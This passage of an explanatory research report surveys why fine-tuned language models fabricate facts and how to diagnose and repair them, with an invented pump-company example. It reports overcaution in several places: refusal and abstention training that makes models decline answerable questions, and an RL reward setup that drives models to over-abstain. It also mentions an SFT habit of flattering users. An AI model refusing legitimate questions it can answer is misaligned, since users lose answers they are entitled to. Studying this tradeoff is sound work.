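The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since many correct answers must also fall below their own average. But the distinction still held when the researchers corrupted the model's internal states at the name and at the last position, which they had not used for sorting. Associated errors depended on the same parts of the network as correct answers, while unassociated errors depended on them much less.

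That makes associated errors very hard to detect. The table shows how well several signals separated each kind of error from Llama's correct answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Internal state at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
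| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

These signals seem to reflect whether the model is recalling something about the person, not whether the answer is true. At one setting, a detector caught 60% of associated errors but also flagged 32% of correct answers. In a batch of 700 correct answers and 100 associated errors, it would flag 60 of the errors and about 225 of the correct answers.

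Refusal training had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it was no better than chance at telling associated errors from correct answers. Training it on associated errors instead hardly helped, since it then refused 33% of the associated kind and 23.5% of the unassociated kind.

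Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. They made up 1% of Llama's answers about the least popular people and 14% about the most popular, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%. The pump company might therefore see associated errors mostly on the products its customers ask about most. If the model gave the casing-bolt torque of 35 Nm for the P-40's coupling bolts, it would be drawing on a real link between the P-40 and that number. Training the model to refuse questions about made-up pump numbers probably wouldn't prevent this error.

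Applying the result to pumps is an inference, because the experiments used general facts, short answers and models with no domain tuning. They also don't show which kind of error factual forgetting produces. In the associative memory that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the model gives the wrong country for Milan because what it retrieves for Milan itself has been disturbed. Such an error would probably look associated, in which case refusal training would tend to miss it.

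### Facts the model stores but does not produce

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the right one stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model usually produced it when given the article's preceding text. They counted it as known if the model usually answered each of four questions about it without that text. Two of the four questions reversed the fact, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" instead of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?"

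GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34% of the facts without step-by-step thinking and 11 to 12% with it. The definitions widen this gap between storage and recall, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. The effect of popularity doesn't depend on this difference in definitions. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones.

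Thinking helped models built for it recover 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not stored. A method that improves recall therefore does little to help a model give the P-40 torque if it never learned that figure, though it might help with general engineering. The share of facts a model fails to store also depends on its size. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion weights, had failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion version. A company that fine-tunes a small open model can expect more missing facts than Calderon and colleagues found in the largest systems.

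Thinking before answering can make a model more accurate, but false facts in its reasoning can lead it to a wrong answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that even meaningless thinking helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 45.7% of one set of questions correctly without reasoning, and 55.4% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think" repeated to the same length. Recalling related facts helped further, but only if those facts were right. On the same set, 71.1% of final answers were correct when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. This difference is inflated because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

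Developers can also train models for better recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, models don't use reasoning to recall stored facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve this. Like reasoning itself, this training works on facts that are already in the weights.

### Errors made with high certainty

Many remedies assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that break this assumption. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, asking each question six times and keeping the questions that a model got right every time. When they asked these again with different, mostly harmless prompts, the models got between 3 and 14% wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", changed its answer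 for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

Across models and measures of certainty, 9 to 43% of the errors on questions a model knew were made with high certainty. These high-certainty errors affected at most about 6% of the questions a model knew, but a confidence threshold lets them through. Methods that abstain when the model is uncertain worked well on errors in general but much less well on high-certainty errors, and prompts asking the model to reflect did worst. Classifiers that use the model's internal states did better.

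This may seem to contradict Cheang and colleagues, who found that internal states were of little use against associated errors. The results may differ because the models in *HACK* had learned the right answer, so their internal states might contain some trace of it. Associated errors can also occur when a model never learned the right answer.

Simhi and colleagues tried correcting errors by adding a vector that moves the model's internal states towards those of true answers. This fixed 13 to 21% of errors where the model had learned the answer, but only 5 to 7% where it hadn't. They also found that two models seldom made the same mistakes on questions whose answers both had learned, with an overlap of 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical, so the pump company couldn't rely on a list of another model's errors to find its own model's errors.

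### When one aim costs another

Even if all errors had one cause, the company would still have to choose between conflicting aims. It wants the model to learn new facts, keep old ones, answer most questions and be right when it answers. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, training only the attention layers protected old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. Recall Rewrite would delete unfamiliar torque values from the company's data, while adding synthetic passages about each pump would put them back. If the company makes refusal labels before teaching the model the torque values, those labels can train it to refuse questions it has just learned to answer.

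Refusal training also makes models decline some answerable questions, as Trust-Align 3B did in the Minecraft test. Thakur and colleagues found the same with the 7B version, which had 24.5% accuracy on answerable questions, compared with 57.9% for the model it was built from.

Thinking can help with one goal and hurt another. It helped the models in Calderon and colleagues' study recall stored facts, but without retrieval it made many of the models in the Minecraft test worse at abstaining.

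Cleaning the data by removing unfamiliar claims could reduce fabrication but also make the model overconfident. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) links poor calibration after domain SFT to training examples that overlap with what the model already knew, and cleaning leaves almost only those examples. However, Xie, Liu and Yao improved calibration by training a model on its own correct answers, so overlap doesn't always harm calibration. The company would have to measure calibration after cleaning its data.

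Reinforcement learning lets developers set a separate reward for each outcome, but this does not reliably balance the aims. If they reward only correct answers, abstaining scores no better than a wrong answer, and both *TruthRL* (2025) and *KARL* (2026) found that models then almost stopped abstaining. Developers can instead give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* found that such a three-way reward preserved a useful amount of abstention, but *KARL* found that it could make a model abstain far too often early in training, with no recovery later.

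The arithmetic explains how that can happen. A common training method samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward r_i with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the pump model gives eight wrong torques and abstains twice. The mean reward is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so A is −0.5 for each wrong answer and +2 for each abstention. Lowering the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.9 doesn't change either value of A, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap between the rewards. On any question the model can't yet answer, training therefore favours abstaining just as strongly when its reward is only slightly higher than that for a wrong answer. The model may stop attempting the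 question before it has had a chance to get it right.

The size of the reward matters when the group also contains correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward moved several models between higher accuracy and fewer wrong answers. It recommends a moderate reward, which worked better for larger models. Adjusting the reward lets a company control this trade-off but doesn't remove it.

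### The best case for a general fix

Some conflicts were weaker than they looked. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation let the model learn nearly all the new facts while forgetting few old ones. It also prevented most of the disturbance inside the model. When the model learned city-like names with self-distillation, the vectors for real places moved by only about 5%, no more than when it learned random identifiers with standard SFT.

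Kaplan and colleagues conclude that hallucinations after SFT are "not an inevitable cost of factual learning". That conclusion is fair for the forgetting they measured, but it doesn't extend to fabrication.

Training a model to recognize when its answers may be wrong can also help on subjects outside the training data. An and Xu's abstention reward, applied to one set of factual questions, still worked reasonably well on general trivia and science. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to report its confidence on general knowledge, arithmetic and trivia. Its confidence then matched its accuracy better on medical and legal questions too, but its accuracy didn't change measurably.

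A strong general model evidently doesn't have to guess on most of the questions it misses. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, compares models by the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, the share of missed questions on which a model guesses instead of declining to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But the rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so it doesn't show how many questions Argon refused that it could have answered.

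These results suggest that the company could start from a model that rarely guesses, teach it the torques with self-distillation and use retrieval for everything else. This combination could cover most of the errors described so far, if the model still rarely guesses after fine-tuning.

### Whether restraint survives domain training

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often doesn't preserve a model's ability to refuse questions. Pletenev and colleagues' model stopped refusing altogether after they taught it ten facts. SFT can also harm calibration. In one setting of *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), standard SFT worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and correctness, by 14.7 points. Adapting the learning rate to the loss still worsened it by 9.1 points.

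The most direct test is *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). After the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of general questions that require combining facts, the model became much less likely to admit ignorance. But 60 training steps on examples with refusals restored much of that tendency. A simple classifier trained on the original model's internal states could also still separate questions with false premises from ordinary ones when applied to the fine-tuned model. Shi and colleagues infer that supervised fine-tuning had suppressed the expression of doubt but left the underlying signal in place.

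They then compared several repairs on models fine-tuned on HotpotQA or on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. "Refusal gap" below means the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, in percentage points and averaged over five tests:

| Repair | HotpotQA: refusal gap | HotpotQA: accuracy | MedMCQA: refusal gap | MedMCQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 30.65% | 34.6 | 10.30% |
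| Worked examples in the prompt | 14.3 | 30.65% | 29.9 | 10.30% |
| Refusals mixed into the domain data | 5.7 | 29.15% | 8.1 | 10.35% |
| SFT on refusals afterwards | 33.4 | 27.05% | 23.7 | 9.60% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 37.4 | 29.00% | 29.6 | 9.49% |
| Preference training (ORPO) | 39.9 | 29.60% | 44.0 | 10.09% |
| Restoring selected neurons | 42.6 | 30.30% | 46.2 | 10.33% |

Mixing refusals into the domain data, the obvious precaution, had the worst result, probably because the model refused almost every question. Its F1 score for spotting unanswerable questions was about 67% on three of the tests, which is what a model would score by refusing everything on a test where half the questions have no answer. This was higher than the unrepaired model's score, so a company that looked only at F1 would have thought the precaution worked.

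Restoring neurons did best. Shi and colleagues used 128 examples about honesty and 128 from the domain task to score each neuron:

$$r = s_{\text{honesty}} \log\frac{s_{\text{honesty}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

Here s measures how strongly the neuron's weights affect the loss on each kind of example. Neurons with a high r matter for honesty but relatively little for the task. In the layers where SFT had changed those neurons most, the researchers restored their weights to the values they had before SFT, then adjusted them to work with the rest of the fine-tuned network. The repair changed about 20% of the model's parameters.

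This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the repair would work for the pump company. The five tests consist largely of questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer, whereas a question about the P-55's torque has a real answer that the model lacks. The domain accuracies are also very low, especially on MedMCQA, so the results don't show that the repair would preserve the skills of a competent domain model.

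Companies may be able to preserve a model's tendency to abstain from questions it can't answer by choosing which training examples to change. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in an example's weight would alter the model's behaviour, to pick 2.5% of the SFT examples. They then replaced the answers in those examples with abstentions. All four models they tested abstained more often on unanswerable questions, and the increase was larger than when they rewrote random examples. Deleting the selected examples or giving them more weight had no reliable effect.

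The same edit worked differently in different models. Rewriting the examples that supposedly encouraged abstention often produced a large early gain that faded as training continued. Rewriting those that supposedly discouraged it often had an effect that grew slowly, though in Gemma 3 4B it didn't produce the largest final change. The benefit of a recipe that a company tuned on one model might therefore fade or be smaller on another.

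None of these experiments started from a model as restrained as Gemini 4 Argon, and none combined new facts, self-distillation and a frozen copy that still refuses, so the attractive plan has not been tested where it is most likely to fail.

### Impossible or only unproven

Showing that no general method can exist requires a proof, and one kind of proof borrows an argument from the theory of computation. It numbers all possible language models and defines the right answer to question n as something other than what model n outputs, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The argument is sound, but it relies on answers defined to make each model fail, and it counts "I don't know" as an error. It also doesn't show how often a model would be wrong about a particular domain, such as pumps.

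The proof by Kalai and colleagues is closer to practice, but it assumes a pretrained model whose output closely matches its training text. It does not rule out a system that avoids hallucination by abstaining. Their example is a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to anything else. This system would never hallucinate, but few customers would want it.

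Without documents, a model can give the correct torque for a pump missing from its training data only by luck. Any general method would therefore have to include retrieval or abstention, and retrieval fails when no document has the answer. To abstain without withholding correct answers, the model must be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it could do that perfectly, there would be no tradeoff between answering more questions and making fewer errors. Cheang and colleagues found that current signals for detecting errors are far from perfect on associated errors, but they didn't show that better signals are impossible.

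The evidence supports the weaker claim that nobody has yet shown a general method. Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and few measured more than two of the company's four aims. Developers' choice of what to measure may explain part of the shortfall. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep damaging calibration as long as developers optimise for accuracy alone. To show a general method, researchers would have to fine-tune several models on the same domain data and report how many new facts each learned, how many old ones it lost, and how often it was wrong or refused needlessly. They would also have to count associated errors separately, because a good average could hide them.

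## Finding the cause and choosing the repair for one model

Because there is no general method, the pump company has to work out why its own model makes errors and repair each kind separately. The figures in this section's worked example are invented. The company tests its fine-tuned model on 500 questions. Of these, 460 have a known answer, and the other 40 are about pumps that appear in no document, so the model should decline to answer them. The model answers 370 of the 460 correctly and 90 incorrectly. It declines 10 of the 40 and invents answers to the other 30, for a total of 120 wrong answers.

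### Sorting the 120 wrong answers

The company should first reread the answers marked wrong, because the grading may be wrong. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a software bug put a stray marker in front of a model's correct answers, and the judge marked them wrong. After the researchers fixed the bug, an apparent loss from fine-tuning turned into a gain.

Suppose all 120 errors are real. One error can fit several causes, so the company applies four tests in a fixed order and assigns each error to the first test it meets:

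| Test | Errors | Repair that fits | Repair that would make matters worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document gives the answer (fabrication) | 30 | Abstention training | Repeating the search until some page turns up |
| The base model answered correctly (forgetting) | 25 | Retraining with self-distillation | More passes over the same replies |
| The answer belongs to a similarly named pump (confusion) | 15 | Filtering the search by product code | More training on similarly named pumps |
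| The training replies contain the answer (not learned) | 50 | Retrieval | Training the model to refuse these questions |

Abstention training is the right repair for the first group but a bad one for the last, because the company has the answers to those 50 questions. A model trained to refuse them may keep refusing even when the manual page is in its prompt.

For the forgetting test, the company uses a simplified version of SLiCK. It samples ten answers from the base model and counts the fact as known if at least five are right. A single answer would not be enough, because a model guessing evenly among ten pressure limits would be right one time in ten. It would get five or more right in only about one of every 600 sets of ten answers.

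The company has to check the samples against the correct answer, not just against each other. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), repeated sampling produced ten identical answers for 154 of 229 questions that models had got wrong, and 93 of those 154 repeated answers were also wrong.

The confusion test can also mislead. If a pump has three similarly named counterparts, each with a different pressure limit, and the model picks at random among nine possible wrong values, about a third of its errors will match a counterpart by chance. A match on an arbitrary seal-kit number is much better evidence of confusion because it is unlikely to happen by chance.

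### Comparing checkpoints question by question

Average accuracy can hide forgetting, because newly correct answers offset the lost ones. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), fine-tuning reduced performance on at least one benchmark outside the training task in 13 of 14 cases, although improvements outnumbered losses by 55 to 30 overall. A Qwen model fine-tuned on medical exam questions fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on grade-school mathematics.

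On multiple-choice tests, some answers change from right to wrong because the first one was a lucky guess. With k options and accuracies a before and after training, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of such changes as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, this gives (0.2/3) × 0.3, or 2% of all questions. If 10% of the answers went from right to wrong, about 8% would remain after the correction. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its formula.)

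A model that no longer answers a question correctly after fine-tuning may still have the answer in its weights. Harmon and colleagues found that a model trained further on code could answer a question about a US president and then carry on writing code, which made the answer hard to extract. The company should ask its model the 25 questions it now gets wrong again, with a few worked examples in the prompt. If the right answers return, the company can change the prompt, which is cheaper than retraining.

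Checkpoints saved during training also show when the model lost each answer. OpenAI's fine-tuning service creates a checkpoint after every epoch but keeps only the last three, according to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. A company that trains its own model can save checkpoints more often, which matters if the model loses answers early in training.

Factual questions alone aren't enough for this comparison. *CapTrack* (2026) compared models before and after legal and medical training and found the greatest losses in robustness and default behaviour rather than in knowledge.

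### Questions about invented products

Customers may rarely ask about a pump that doesn't exist, so the company has to write such questions itself. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple way to do this by replacing only the name in a real question. For example, "What is the torque for the casing bolts on the P-40?" becomes the same question about a P-47, which doesn't exist. Any difference in the model's response then comes from the name.

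Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, invented 62,411 names by recombining parts of real terms, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any that appeared in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. The company can likewise check its invented numbers against its own catalogue, old price lists and competitors' products.

Six widely used models accepted an invented name in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. The company should therefore ask for the P-47's torque or seal kit, as a customer would, rather than ask whether it exists.

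It should put the same questions to the base model. Jung and Gonen found that domain training could change the rate at which models answered in either direction:

| Domain | Base model | Domain model |
|---|---|---|
| Law: Mistral 7B, SaulLM 7B | 63.79% | 89.69% |
| Medicine: Mistral 7B, BioMistral 7B | 66.79% | 76.02% |
| Medicine: Gemma 3 4B, MedGemma 4B | 90.13% | 47.22% |

A model can also achieve a low rate by refusing too much. The models that declined invented names most often also tended to decline more real ones. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) therefore includes obscure facts and real names that sound invented, such as Vanuatu. For the pump company, the equivalent would be discontinued pumps and pumps with unusual codes.

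The company also has to read some of the refusals. Jung and Gonen found false information in 17.2% of the 64 refusals they inspected, usually about a related subject. A reply such as "I have no data on the P-47, but the P-40 takes 53 Nm" would count as a correct abstention but still give the customer the wrong torque for the P-40.

### Tracing an error to training examples

If the model gives 42 Nm for the P-47, the easiest way to look for a source is to search the 10,000 replies for "42 Nm". Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, built a tool for its OLMo models that searches about 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds long, distinctive passages in a model's output that also appear word for word in its training data (Liu, 2025, *Going beyond open data*).

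Ai2's 13B model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. The tool found post-training examples containing the false date, so Ai2 removed such statements from the 32B model's post-training data. Liu does not report whether the 32B model still gave a false date. As Ai2's researchers told GeekWire, finding a matching passage also doesn't prove that it caused the output.

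Influence functions look for causes more directly. They score each training example z by its estimated effect on a chosen behaviour f:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

Here 𝓛 is the loss on z. The two gradients (∇) are the directions in which moving the weights increases f and the loss on z, respectively. The matrix H describes how the total training loss curves around the current weights. A positive score means that giving z more weight should strengthen the behaviour.

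Luo and colleagues used this method in the abstention experiment in the previous section. Their f was the average log-probability of an abstaining reply to 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They scored 64,000 SFT examples and selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring. In separate runs, they deleted one of these sets, doubled its weight, or replaced its answers with stock abstentions drawn from 80 templates. They retrained from the same starting model each time, with the data in the same order.

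Only rewriting changed abstention reliably. Each cell below gives the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, followed by the share of its abstentions that were correct:

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4%, 66.3% | 38.5%, 66.3% | 43.0%, 63.1% | 49.0%, 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5%, 74.6% | 47.6%, 67.2% | 56.1%, 69.4% | 63.2%, 63.8% |
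| Gemma3-4B | 42.0%, 72.5% | 47.5%, 72.3% | 62.8%, 66.0% | 49.3%, 71.7% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9%, 77.0% | 50.2%, 72.7% | 59.7%, 70.7% | 63.3%, 67.7% |

When Luo and colleagues rewrote the lowest-scoring examples, OLMo2-7B's accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 70.1% without the rewriting. The model abstained correctly more often, but extra needless abstentions seem to have cancelled the gain. The accuracy figures suggest that these needless abstentions were a larger penalty than the minor one the paper describes.

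They also tried the method on refusals of harmful requests. On one test, OLMo2-7B's safety score rose from 0.792 to 0.880 when they rewrote the highest-scoring examples. It was 0.779 when they doubled the weight of those examples and 0.784 when they deleted the lowest-scoring ones. But rewriting also cut the score on XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, from 0.516 to 0.252.

To use this method, the pump company would write questions about invented pumps, pair them with abstentions, and score its 10,000 replies against those pairs. It would then rewrite about 250 of the replies. These would lose their torques and part numbers, which retrieval would have to supply. Using questions about pumps is important because the gains in Luo and colleagues' experiment didn't reliably extend to questions that lacked necessary context. The company could save money by scoring the replies with a small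 model, since examples chosen with OLMo2-1B generally worked better than random ones in the other three models.

Other research supports the finding that deleting examples often does little. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee studied seven habits that OLMo 3 7B showed after SFT, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that several tracing methods identified as causing each habit. This generally reduced the habits no more than removing random examples did, except for refusals of harmful requests. Even removing all the bold type from the training data didn't reduce bold type in the answers.

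Deletion did work when the bad examples came from one narrow source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and the model trained on them gave harmful answers 18.72% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a judging model rated worst cut that rate to zero, while removing 6,000 at random lowered it only to 13.94%. Deletion should therefore help the pump company with a batch of replies copied from an outdated price list, but it probably won't remove a confident tone that runs through all 10,000 replies.

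### Four repairs and a recount

After each repair, the company runs all 500 questions again and counts correct answers that have turned into wrong ones or refusals. The figures below are still invented:

| Stage | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: invented | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 370 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 120 |
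| Self-distillation | 386 | 74 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 104 |
| Retrieval added | 420 | 37 | 3 | 18 | 22 | 59 |
| Search filtered by product code | 438 | 17 | 5 | 30 | 10 | 27 |
| Abstention training | 424 | 11 | 25 | 37 | 3 | 14 |

Retraining with self-distillation restores 20 of the 25 forgotten answers. It also loses four specifications that the first version had learned, so the net gain is 16.

Retrieval then supplies 45 of the 54 specifications that the model lacks. But the search sometimes returns the page for a similarly named pump, which makes eight previously right answers wrong and raises confusions from 15 to 23. The search misses the right page for three other questions, and the model now refuses to answer them.

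Filtering by product code fixes 20 of the 23 confusions. When no document covers a pump, the filtered search returns nothing, so the model invents fewer answers. The model also refuses questions from two customers who used an old product name, because the filter doesn't recognise it. Adding old names to the index would fix this.

Abstention training comes last because its labels have to reflect what the repaired system can answer. It removes 13 more wrong answers, but the model also refuses 14 questions it had been answering correctly. If a right answer scores one point and a refusal scores zero, this raises the total score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 14/13, or about 1.1 points. The company should accept the change for questions about bolt torques, where the penalty suggested earlier was nine points, but should probably keep the previous version for questions about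 paint colours.

The company can also set a limit in advance on how many correct answers it loses to abstention. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a separate veto that can replace an answer with an abstention. It sets the veto's threshold by measuring how many originally correct answers the veto removes on held-out data.

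Small net gains may be noise. A rough check is whether the number of answers fixed minus the number broken, divided by the square root of their total, is above 2. Self-distillation fixed 20 and broke 4, which passes at (20 − 4)/√24, or 3.3. In *SpatialSkill* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, one model corrected 87 errors and made 61 new ones, which gives 2.1. Another corrected 70 and made 56, which gives only 1.2.

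The company should also keep a second set of questions that it doesn't look at until the repairs are finished. All four rounds of repairs were aimed at the same 500 questions, so the final count of 14 is probably lower than it would be for 500 questions from new customers.

### What laboratories and deployers report

Few laboratories or deployers seem to have published before-and-after accounts of repairing a fine-tuned model's fabrications, though general advice is easier to find. Ai2's false date is a rare first-hand case, but it has no published follow-up count.

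OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends adding examples that target the remaining faults and checking whether existing examples cause them. It warns that a model may learn to invent information if the training answers contain details missing from the conversation, which is an instance of the imitation problem. It also warns that a model trained on too many refusals will refuse too often, for example if 60% of the training answers are "I cannot answer this" when only 5% of answers in use should be.

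If a model doesn't follow its training data closely enough, OpenAI suggests training for one or two more epochs, mainly for tasks with a single ideal answer. Looking up a bolt torque is such a task, but the advice could backfire for the pump company. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, long training on unknown facts also damaged the model's knowledge of facts it had already learned. The company would have to check its forgotten questions after every extra epoch.

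OpenAI tells customers to build their tests before fine-tuning, hold back part of the dataset, and compare the fine-tuned model with the base model. Held-back replies test tone and familiar questions well, but they won't reveal fabrications about undocumented pumps, because every question in the dataset has a reply.

In *Finetuning Causes Hallucination*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked for help with a model that hallucinated after fine-tuning to teach it abbreviations. A respondent advised putting the abbreviations in the prompt or retrieving them, because fine-tuning wasn't meant to teach new knowledge. The thread is only an anecdote, but the diagnosis matches the 50 errors in the pump example.

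### Where patches fail

A repair may correct the answer to the reported question but not the answers to related ones. The clearest evidence comes from model editing, which changes a model's weights directly to replace one fact. *SUIT* (2025) tested three editing methods on 100 facts about well-known subjects. The edited models were right about facts that followed logically from the edit in only 19 to 26% of cases, and all three methods scored zero on one kind of question that combined the new fact with another. The company might change the model's torque value for the P-40 from 35 to 40 Nm and find that the model still uses 35 when a customer asks whether the P-40 or the P-55 needs more torque.

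Fine-tuning on a corrected reply is a different procedure, so these rates don't carry over directly, but the same tests apply. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) lists several, including paraphrases, other names for the subject, questions that need a second step, and unrelated facts that should stay the same. The company could write one question of each type for each corrected torque value.

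A repair can also damage seemingly unrelated facts that the model represents in a similar way. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes these side effects from those on other facts about the same subject. The amount of damage varies between models. In *RESCUE* (2026), five repairs in a row left Qwen3-8B's two mathematics scores unchanged, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 73% to 76% on one test and fell from 48% to 42% on the other.

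Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which right answers would be lost between successive releases of open models. On one programming benchmark, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296 problems, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of these. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to an answer often added useful information. No signal worked best on every kind of task, so the company still has to rerun the full test after a change.

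Repairs made through training are also lost when the model is retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of several models, including GPT-4.1 nano, and January 6, 2027 as the date when remaining customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs. Microsoft lists March 31, 2027 as the retirement date for deployments of fine-tuned GPT-4o. A company that trains an open model can keep it for as long as it likes, but will have to repeat the diagnosis if it moves to a better one. It can reuse its manuals, product-code filter and test questions, but not its refusal labels or lists of known facts.

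The tests also need maintenance. If the company launches a real P-47 next year, every training example that teaches the model to decline questions about it will be wrong.
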